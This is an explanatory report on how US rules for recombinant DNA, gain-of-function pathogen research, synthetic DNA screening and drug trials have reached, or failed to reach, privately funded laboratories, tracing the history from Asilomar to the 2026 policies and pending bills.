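The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that the alternatives cannot fully match embryonic cells. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that the society cited late-stage US trials of embryonic cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. The society also said that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money already could not pay for destroying embryos. That claim is a little too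 strong, because a laboratory may be less willing to derive a line that NIH-funded scientists cannot use.

The pause resembles Bush's cut-off date, although scientists now have hundreds of approved lines instead of about 21. The pause also weakens NIH's influence over private laboratories. They can still derive new lines where state law allows, but those lines cannot be approved while the registry is closed, even if the laboratories follow NIH's consent rules.

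## Recombinant DNA: companies outside the NIH Guidelines

NIH had faced the problem of private laboratories long before stem cell research, when biologists learned to move genes between species. In a recombinant DNA experiment, a scientist uses enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and splice it into a small loop of DNA, then puts the loop into a bacterium or another cell. The cell copies the gene whenever it divides and can often make the protein the gene encodes. This is how drug companies came to produce human insulin from bacteria.

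NIH issued safety rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976. The rules applied only to recipients of NIH funding, although companies were planning to grow altered bacteria in far larger quantities than any university needed.

### The pause, Asilomar and the Guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. They also asked NIH to write guidelines. No government had ordered the pause, and it applied to scientists regardless of who paid them.

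According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 150 people from 15 countries attended the meeting that followed, in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume if scientists took precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The organizers limited the agenda to safety and left out wider ethical questions.

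NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time the next day. It drafted the Guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976, which relied on two kinds of protection. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using weakened microbes, such as bacteria that needed nutrients they would not find outside the laboratory. The Guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including any that gave microbes the genes for certain toxins, and generally limited cultures to 10 litres.

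NIH could suspend or end an institution's funding if its scientists broke the Guidelines. At first the Guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. By 1980 they covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research, including projects that someone else funded. Other federal agencies told their grantees to follow the Guidelines, but a company with no federal grant did not have to.

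### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Officials knew about this gap before they published the Guidelines. Three weeks earlier, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had met some 30 representatives of industry, who told him that companies were already doing some of the research. They hesitated to promise to follow the rules, mainly because they feared exposing trade secrets. In July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the Guidelines to everyone, and Ford set up an interagency committee chaired by Fredrickson.

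The committee looked at existing laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous transport and communicable disease. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all the research. The committee recommended a new law, under which everyone using recombinant DNA would register their projects and the government would license their facilities. It wanted the law to cover production as well, because nobody could say exactly where research ended and production began.

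Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, in April 1977. In *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, Latker called it "precedent setting" because scientists would have to register their projects before starting them, "whether publicly or privately funded". Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified about them. S. 1217 and the main House bill, H.R. 11192, both got through committee, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, but neither reached the floor.

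One reason was opposition from scientists. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled inviting scientific leaders to NIH in February 1977 to hear passages from the proposed laws, including their heavy penalties. Many had paid little attention to the bills until then. They and their professional societies soon began lobbying Congress, especially against S. 1217.

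Scientists could also point to new evidence that the risk was lower than they had feared. Most of it concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had tested the strain, told NIH that using it posed no danger to people. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics. Another group found that bacteria could exchange genes with higher organisms naturally, which made the laboratory technique seem less novel. Scientists circulated these findings in Congress, some before publication.

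The scientists had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the evidence on K-12 was good, and Fredrickson thought NIH should have consulted infection experts much earlier. About 80 percent of experiments used K-12, but the bills would also have covered the rest, and there were still questions about that work, which included research on viruses and plant diseases.

Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override stricter city and state rules. In June 1978 six senators, including Kennedy, wrote to the health secretary, Joseph Califano, that Congress would probably not pass a bill and that he should use the powers he already had. A 1980 bill would only have required people outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on that either.

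Congress passed no law covering private recombinant DNA research, although the administration had asked for one and influential senators supported it. Once the danger seemed small, few legislators were willing to fight the scientists over it. Abortion politics, which did much to block federal rules on embryos, played little part here.

### Registering with NIH

In December 1978 Califano asked the FDA to require any firm seeking approval for a product made with recombinant DNA to show that it had followed the Guidelines. Critics questioned whether the FDA had the legal power to do this. NIH and the FDA instead drafted a voluntary procedure, which NIH added to the Guidelines in January 1980.

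Under this procedure, a company could set up a biosafety committee like a university's and register its experiments with NIH. Companies wanted NIH's approval to exceed the 10-litre limit on cultures, because commercial production needed much more. Eli Lilly and Genentech, which were developing insulin from bacteria, were among the first to apply. From October 1979, NIH approved cultures of up to 750 litres on condition that its observers could inspect the plants, and the observers made at least one visit.

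Protecting trade secrets was the hardest part to arrange. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, with an exception for confidential business information. A company could send NIH its records for a check before formally submitting them. If an official decided that the law would require their release, NIH returned them, and the company could choose not to submit them. The RAC discussed company applications in closed session. Some members objected to the secrecy and stayed away, which narrowed the range of opinion on the committee.

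Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply. The extent of their compliance is hard to know, because a company that didn't want to register could stay silent. NIH also gave up most of its means of checking the companies that did register. Under procedures the RAC adopted in September 1980, a company's own committee decided whether its plant met the standards. RAC members could visit to gather information, but NIH could not punish a company for what they found.

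The RAC was also poorly equipped for the job. It began reviewing industrial applications in September 1979 but had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. In May 1979 its members had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for making the Guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but Califano continued with the voluntary scheme. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the RAC appeared to endorse projects over which it had no authority.

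### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, Massachusetts, made its own rules. In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory at P3, the second-highest level of containment, and some of its scientists objected. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to stop all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA research while a board of residents studied the matter.

The board had seven members, among them a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. According to Talbot, none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council passed an ordinance along those lines in February. It covered every laboratory in the city, public or private, and violators could be fined.

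The Cambridge ordinance was a small law that applied to everyone in the city, and a group of non-specialists had worked out its terms in a few months while Congress was still holding hearings. It did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, chose Cambridge for its American laboratories, and in 1981 the city revised the ordinance to cover commercial work. Companies there at least knew what the city expected and could tell their neighbours that they were obeying the law.

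A few other places followed, including Princeton in New Jersey, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, and the states of New York and Maryland. Fredrickson saw the possible "Balkanization" of research as one of the most serious threats of the period, since a scientist might face different rules in every town. But most of these jurisdictions adopted the NIH Guidelines with modest additions, and few others joined them. The larger drawback of local rules, as with California's stem cell law, was that a company could avoid them by building elsewhere.

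### Why companies complied

Liability gave companies a reason to comply even where no ordinance applied. If an altered microbe had made someone ill, a court would probably have used the Guidelines to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company that had ignored them would have had a very weak defense. But the victim would have had to show where the microbe came from, which could be difficult.

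Companies also needed local people to accept them, and promising to follow the same rules as the universities was an easy way to reassure them. The Cambridge dispute had shown that a city could halt research at two of the country's most powerful universities, and a new company had much less influence.

The main political reason for companies to follow the NIH Guidelines voluntarily was to keep Congress from passing a statute. An accident or a public refusal to cooperate might have revived the bills, which included licences and penalties. This threat was strongest for companies that had been through the hearings of 1977. Firms that entered the field in the 1980s had less reason to fear a law, and some observers worried that they would take shortcuts to catch up.

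Compliance was also fairly cheap, because drug manufacturers already had to keep their products free of contamination and the precautions for large cultures were much the same. NIH kept relaxing the rules as well. By the end of 1980, about 97 percent of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review, and in 1981 NIH exempted most work with K-12. Some scientists wanted to make the Guidelines a voluntary code for everyone, but in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for NIH-funded institutions.

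The early rules did delay some research. While NIH prohibited cloning hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's head start, and some drug companies had to wait while they built better containment facilities.

### Control moves to products

In the 1980s companies wanted to release altered organisms outdoors, where laboratory containment could not help. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, planned to spray strawberry plants with bacteria altered to protect the plants from frost. It sought NIH's approval voluntarily, but it also needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated the bacteria as a pesticide. In 1986 the EPA learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without permission. The agency suspended the permit and fined the company $20,000, which it later reduced.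 NIH could not have imposed either penalty because it did not fund the company.

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among agencies that already had legal powers. The FDA would review drugs and foods, the EPA would review pesticides and some microbes with other uses, and the Department of Agriculture would oversee organisms that might harm crops. The agencies were to judge a product by its properties and intended use, on the assumption that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself. For example, the FDA would regulate companies that made insulin from bacteria, just as it already regulated those that extracted it from pigs.

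The framework closed much of the gap for products, because these laws applied regardless of who had paid for the research and the agencies could enforce them. It also required no new law from Congress. But each agency could act only within its existing statutes, which Congress had written for other purposes. Those statutes might barely apply to a company doing early research in a closed laboratory, years away from a product. The Guidelines remained the main biosafety rules for that work, and companies without NIH money still followed them by choice. The edition in the Federal Register (1994) kept a section headed "Voluntary Compliance".

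### Did voluntary compliance work?

The case for the voluntary system is that companies developed a new industry under it without any known serious harm. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Companies also took the Guidelines seriously. Lilly and Genentech applied for permission to use larger vats when no law required them to. NIH could loosen its rules within months as evidence came in, whereas a statute passed in 1977 would probably have kept some rules based on mistaken fears in force for years.

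A sceptic could reply that the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so the absence of accidents is little evidence that the system worked. If K-12 was harmless, careless companies would have had a clean record too. On safety, this is the stronger argument. A fair test would need a dangerous experiment and a company with a good commercial reason to cut corners, and the two seldom occurred together under the Guidelines.

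The record of violations is also hard to interpret. By late 1980 NIH knew of three violations of the Guidelines, all at universities. But universities had to report violations, and their students and rival scientists could see what was going on. Outsiders were much less likely to learn of a violation inside a company.

The case shows that companies will follow a voluntary standard when it is easy to meet and they expect something worse if they refuse. It is much weaker evidence that they will comply when doing so means giving up a valuable product or falling behind a competitor. Advanced Genetic Sciences broke a legally binding rule while racing to be first with an outdoor test.

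### The 2026 draft policy

NIH plans to replace the Guidelines. On August 19, 2026, it published a draft biosafety policy, with comments due by October 19. The draft covers microbes that cause disease in people, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), whether or not anyone has altered a gene. It leaves out genetically modified plants, which the Guidelines cover.

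The new policy would still be a funding condition. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it would apply to all covered research that NIH supports and to all other covered research at an institution that receives "any NIH funding". That is broader than the present rule, which applies only if the institution has NIH support specifically for recombinant or synthetic DNA research. A company with an NIH grant for an unrelated project could therefore have to follow the policy in its privately funded pathogen research.

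Outsiders would be able to see more of what happens at these institutions. They can now request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones they don't have to send to NIH. They would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years. In return, biosafety committees could let one or a few members approve some kinds of low-risk research without a full meeting.

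The policy would not impose these duties on a company with no NIH funding. NIH asked the public for ways of "encouraging voluntary compliance" at such institutions, fifty years after Fredrickson asked industry much the same question. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. A company could then avoid posting its accidents online by turning down NIH's money, unless another law required it to disclose them.

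## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA: rules that follow federal money

For more than a decade, the US government has regulated experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous mainly by deciding which ones it will pay for. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to find a way to oversee this research when it receives no federal money. In 2026 they issued one policy on pathogen research and another on synthetic DNA, but both are still conditions on federal funding, as is NIH's draft biosafety policy.

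### From bird flu to the 2024 policy

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH paid for both projects. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or someone deliberately copying the virus. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

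In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded scientists to pause as well, but could not require them to. NIH's director later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS began requiring committee review of such proposals before funding them. Over the next five years the committee reviewed only a handful, and HHS did not publish the members' names. In 2024 the White House combined this system with separate rules for research that someone could use to cause harm. Universities had prepared for the new policy to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research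 and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but Trump ordered a replacement on May 5.

All these rules depended on federal money. A separate 2014 policy covered slightly more research: a university with federal life science funding had to review certain experiments on 15 listed agents even if a private donor paid for them. Experiments on other agents could still go without federal review.

In 2022, researchers at Boston University gave an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant and tested the result in mice. An official at NIH's infectious disease institute said the agency would have wanted to discuss the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH because it had funded the experiment itself, although NIH grants had helped develop the tools used in the work. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission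 had approved the experiment, but federal reviewers never considered it.

### The Select Agent rules

The Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of who funds the work. It covers dozens of dangerous microbes and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Congress first regulated transfers of these agents in 1996, the year after an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections, and let the FBI check everyone who has access to the agents. Possessing a listed agent without registering is a crime.

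No overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security, and the Congressional Research Service calls this programme a "partial exception". The rules apply only to listed agents, so a scientist working with an unlisted one may need no federal permission, however risky the experiment. The COVID-19 virus was not on the list in 2022, so the Boston team did not need approval under these rules either.

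### The order of May 2025

Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", the government's term for work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain specified ways. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to replace the 2024 policy.

The order also gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money, and to propose legislation wherever the government's existing powers fell short. A president can tell agencies how to spend their grants, but generally needs a statute to forbid a private company from doing an experiment.

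The 180 days ended on November 1, 2025. OSTP released its replacement for the 2024 policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after its own deadline. The replacement left the question of private research to a working group of agencies, which would "explore" further action.

### What the July 2026 policy bars

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier frameworks allowed agencies to fund risky experiments after a review. Broadly, dangerous gain-of-function research is work that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread, or harder to prevent, treat or detect, if the result could seriously damage public health, farming, the economy or national security. The policy also bars agencies from funding life science research in countries the government lists as a concern,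 or by listed institutions and people abroad.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that might produce one of these results. A scientist who wants federal money for such an experiment must first weigh its risks and benefits with a committee at their institution. If an agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it stays out of the prohibited category; better containment alone is not enough. A new national review body then has about 90 days to advise the agency. The policy offers a faster review for emergencies and for work critical to national security.

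Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly enters the prohibited category, the scientist must stop work and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years.

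Universities and other funded institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension of funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Research with private money

Suppose a university has an NIH grant for cancer research, and a foundation pays another of its laboratories to do dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy requires the university to identify the foundation's project and report it once a year to its main federal funder in the life sciences. The policy does not forbid the project or send it to the national review body. The university is only "strongly encouraged" to have procedures for preventing and stopping such work.

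This still gives federal officials more information than they have about privately funded embryo research, where NIH has no role. The agencies must report what they learn to the White House each year. The public may learn much less, because agencies will treat the universities' reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. The review body must publish its recommendations each year, but those concern proposals for federal money.

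A company with no federal funding does not have to report anything under the policy. The government strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect whether it can get federal grants and contracts later. That warning matters mainly to companies that plan to seek federal money, such as a young biotechnology company that hopes to win a defence contract.

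The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that additional "statutory action is required" to stop all such research and all funding of it by American organizations. This oversight gap is unusually well documented because the officials responsible for the rules have themselves said that they cannot close it alone.

### The dispute over the ban

The government argues that the possible benefits of some experiments clearly do not justify the risks, so nobody should do them anywhere. In an opinion article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" and that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks. The policy defines dangerous research by its likely results instead of by a list of microbes,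 which should help it cover new or unlisted pathogens.

Scientists have disagreed about such restrictions since before the 2014 pause. The group Scientists for Science argued that year that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and needed to do so to understand, prevent and treat disease. In 2023 more than 150 virologists warned that poorly designed restrictions could harm research on vaccines and treatments. Other scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the likely benefits of a few experiments could not justify the risk of a pandemic.

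A more practical objection is that the restrictions are too broad. Researchers who develop a drug or vaccine need to know how a microbe might evade it, and studying this can bring ordinary medical research close to the prohibited category. In July 2025 *Science* reported that NIH was suspending dozens of pathogen studies under Trump's order, including some on tuberculosis. Under the 2026 policy, the assessment should take into account a possible contribution to medical countermeasures, and it excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists must still predict what an experiment will produce, and a wrong prediction could cost a whole university its funding. Universities may therefore turn down useful work that the policy would allow.

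The objection about breadth is a good reason to define the prohibited category narrowly, but not to treat privately funded experiments differently. If an experiment is too dangerous for anyone to attempt, as the government maintains, then a law covering everyone would fit its reasoning better than a funding ban.

### Does risky research move elsewhere?

Critics of funding bans often warn that scientists will move the work to private or foreign laboratories, where US officials know less about it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens already has no federal funding. Rules tied to federal funding can miss this research, but the estimate does not show that any of it left the federal system because of a ban.

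The 2014 pause is the closest test of the warning, and it offers little support for it. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's best-known flu projects seem to have stayed on hold until they received federal approval, which became public in 2019. In the spring of 2014, several months before the pause began, NIH awarded the grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. That timing undercuts the popular claim that the pause sent the research there. The work was federally funded, and its critics' main complaint is that NIH supervised it badly.

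Stem cell research offers better evidence of movement. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found in 2012 that after President Bush limited federal funding in 2001, American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. It recovered after 2003, largely through leading universities and scientists with foreign collaborators. Money and partnerships from elsewhere apparently replaced some of the federal support.

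Pathogen research might not move to other funders as stem cell research did. Stem cell scientists could turn to disease charities, biotechnology investors and California's taxpayers, who all hoped for cures. Few investors can expect to profit from making a virus more dangerous, and high-containment laboratories are expensive to build and run. Foreign governments may have their own reasons to fund the work, but they could do so with or without an American ban.

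A law that applies to everyone can also drive scientists away or discourage them. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the Select Agent rules in 2002. They reported in 2010 that the number of papers and authors had grown, although each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The growth suggests that scientists will put up with demanding rules if there is enough money for the work, but it does not show that the rules were harmless, because spending on biodefence rose steeply in those years.

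*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts how the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas led to calls for tighter biosecurity. A private laboratory can evidently escape official notice, but there is no sign that this one existed because its owners had lost a federal grant.

The claim that bans push pathogen research elsewhere is plausible but still mostly conjecture. The July policy should produce some evidence, because federally funded institutions will have to report their privately funded projects every year. Those reports will not cover laboratories abroad or companies without federal money, where the critics expect much of the work to go.

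### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order an organism's genes from a company that builds DNA chemically from a sequence they send, so they no longer need a sample of the organism. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA this way. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA that cost about $100,000. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a private company, funded the project in the hope of developing a vaccine.

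Screening is meant to stop dangerous orders before they leave the supplier. Software compares the customer's sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse the order. Companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and the government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

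Voluntary screening left large gaps. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding. Scientists with federal life science money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the government's requirements, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Cerles and colleagues describe a plan to start by screening sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and to lower the threshold to 50 in October 2026. Trump's order interrupted this plan by requiring OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. OSTP took 18 months, and during that time suppliers and universities did not know which requirements the government would enforce.

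The replacement came out on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit security group, sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- A supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, for orders of 50 nucleotides or more.
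- It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, the government largely relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the penalty may apply to the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

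### Reaching private buyers through their suppliers

A private laboratory that takes no federal grants still needs a source of DNA. If its supplier also sells to universities, the supplier needs verified screening software and trained staff to keep those customers. It may then screen everyone's orders, because one system is simpler to run than two and a dangerous sale could ruin its reputation. The private laboratory's orders would then be screened even though grant rules don't apply to it.

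This influence also extends abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet US standards. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to an international consortium whose members commit to screening.

But the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the policy does not require a certified supplier to screen its private customers' orders. A supplier that sells only to private customers has even less reason to screen. Screening costs about $15 an order, by one estimate in Cerles and colleagues. That cost has stayed fairly constant while DNA has become cheaper, so a supplier that skips screening can gain a growing price advantage. Cerles and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 15 percent of suppliers worldwide screen orders for dangerous sequences. The share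 of orders screened is probably higher, because big companies are more likely to screen, but someone who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier willing to sell without it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening.

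*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes experts who welcomed the policy but identified other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that someone could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole sequence. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, leaving those already in laboratories open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it. She added that scientists can alter DNA without ordering a new sequence.

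NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties, which the policy makes subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University said it was uncertain whether the agency would get the money to do a great deal of work in a short time. A future administration could also change the policy without asking Congress.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would make suppliers directly responsible for screening. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules.

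| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Buyers with federal life science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells machines for making it, to people in the United States |
| Privately funded buyers | Outside the policy | Suppliers would have to screen their orders too |
| Penalties | Loss of federal funding, and up to five years without more | Court orders, and damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organization |
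| How it could change | A new administration could rewrite it | Commerce could revise the rules, but only Congress could remove the duty |

The bill also addresses Esvelt's concern about split orders. Suppliers would report suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect related requests without exposing customers' private data. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years. The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a law that also covers exports.

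The House bill, H.R. 10197, has a similar purpose. According to its official title, given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, it is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it would regulate sales regardless of who funds the buyer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes both bills as bipartisan, sees strengths in each, and wants their sponsors to combine them.

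Many of the companies that would have to comply support mandatory screening. In June 2026 executives of American DNA manufacturers joined Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter asking for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen would benefit from a law because their competitors would have to bear the same cost. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can favour large companies over small ones, which find compliance harder to afford. They suggest developing a market in outside screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

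Congress has made more progress with a weaker bill, H.R. 3029, which directs NIST to help develop voluntary screening standards (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The House passed it in July 2026 and it went to the Senate, according to BillTrack50.

Even S. 3741 would not regulate pathogen experiments themselves, though it would require OSTP to report on gaps in biosafety law and recommend new powers. Another Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review dangerous research, but the board would review only research proposed for federal funding.

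S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10197 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 12, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging Congress to act on both. It hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins on January 3, 2027. If the bills have not passed by then, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

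## Drug trials: duties attached to approval and publication

Drug companies pay for most trials of new medicines in the United States, and they work under closer supervision than many scientists with federal grants. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and must show the agency its evidence before it can sell the drug. For decades, though, companies could keep unfavourable results from almost everyone outside the agency.

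### The 1962 law

From 1938, companies had to give the FDA test results for a new drug before selling it. According to an FDA history of drug trials, the law did not specify what kinds of test, although officials could block a drug or demand more data. In the years before 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence that many drugs worked. His reforms gained support after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

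Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. According to *For Consumers*, an FDA account of the law, companies now had to prove that a drug was effective, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. In such a study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, called the new rule "a revolutionary requirement" in FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*.

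The law also made the FDA's approval compulsory, whereas before 1962 a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. The law required researchers to obtain informed consent, with a broad exception for doctors who thought that asking would harm the patient. Congress imposed this duty on private drug trials ten years before the government ended its own study at Tuskegee.

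### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company usually begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then files an investigational new drug application and waits 30 days in case the FDA objects. In phase 1, the company tests the drug on a few dozen people, mainly for safety and dosage. In phase 2, it looks for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 it tests the drug on hundreds or thousands of patients. The company must promptly report serious, unexpected side effects, and the FDA can halt a trial at any stage.

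The FDA's rules on consent and review boards also apply to each trial, whoever pays for it. The board does not have to belong to a university. Many companies hire commercial boards, which have a reason to please their customers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asked several boards to approve a trial of a made-up surgical gel. Two refused, but Coast IRB, a commercial board in Colorado, approved it. Coast closed soon after the test became public.

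The FDA is harder to mislead than a journal. Its statisticians receive data on individual patients and can redo the company's analysis, which a journal's reviewers rarely do. They also know about trials that the company never published. Companies have a strong reason to provide what the statisticians ask for, because they cannot sell the drug if they refuse.

### Results that doctors could not see

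Universities ran most company-funded trials until the 1990s. Thomas Bodenheimer, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2000 that universities' share of the industry's spending on trials had fallen from 80 percent in 1991 to 40 percent in 1998. Much of the rest went to commercial contractors, which could often recruit patients and finish trials faster. Unlike professors, who might insist on the right to publish, contractors normally had no interest in publishing. The sponsor kept the data and decided what to do with them.

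Doctors could therefore get a misleading picture of a drug even when the FDA had an accurate one. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals had published only three of the other 36 as negative. Another 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and 22 were not published.

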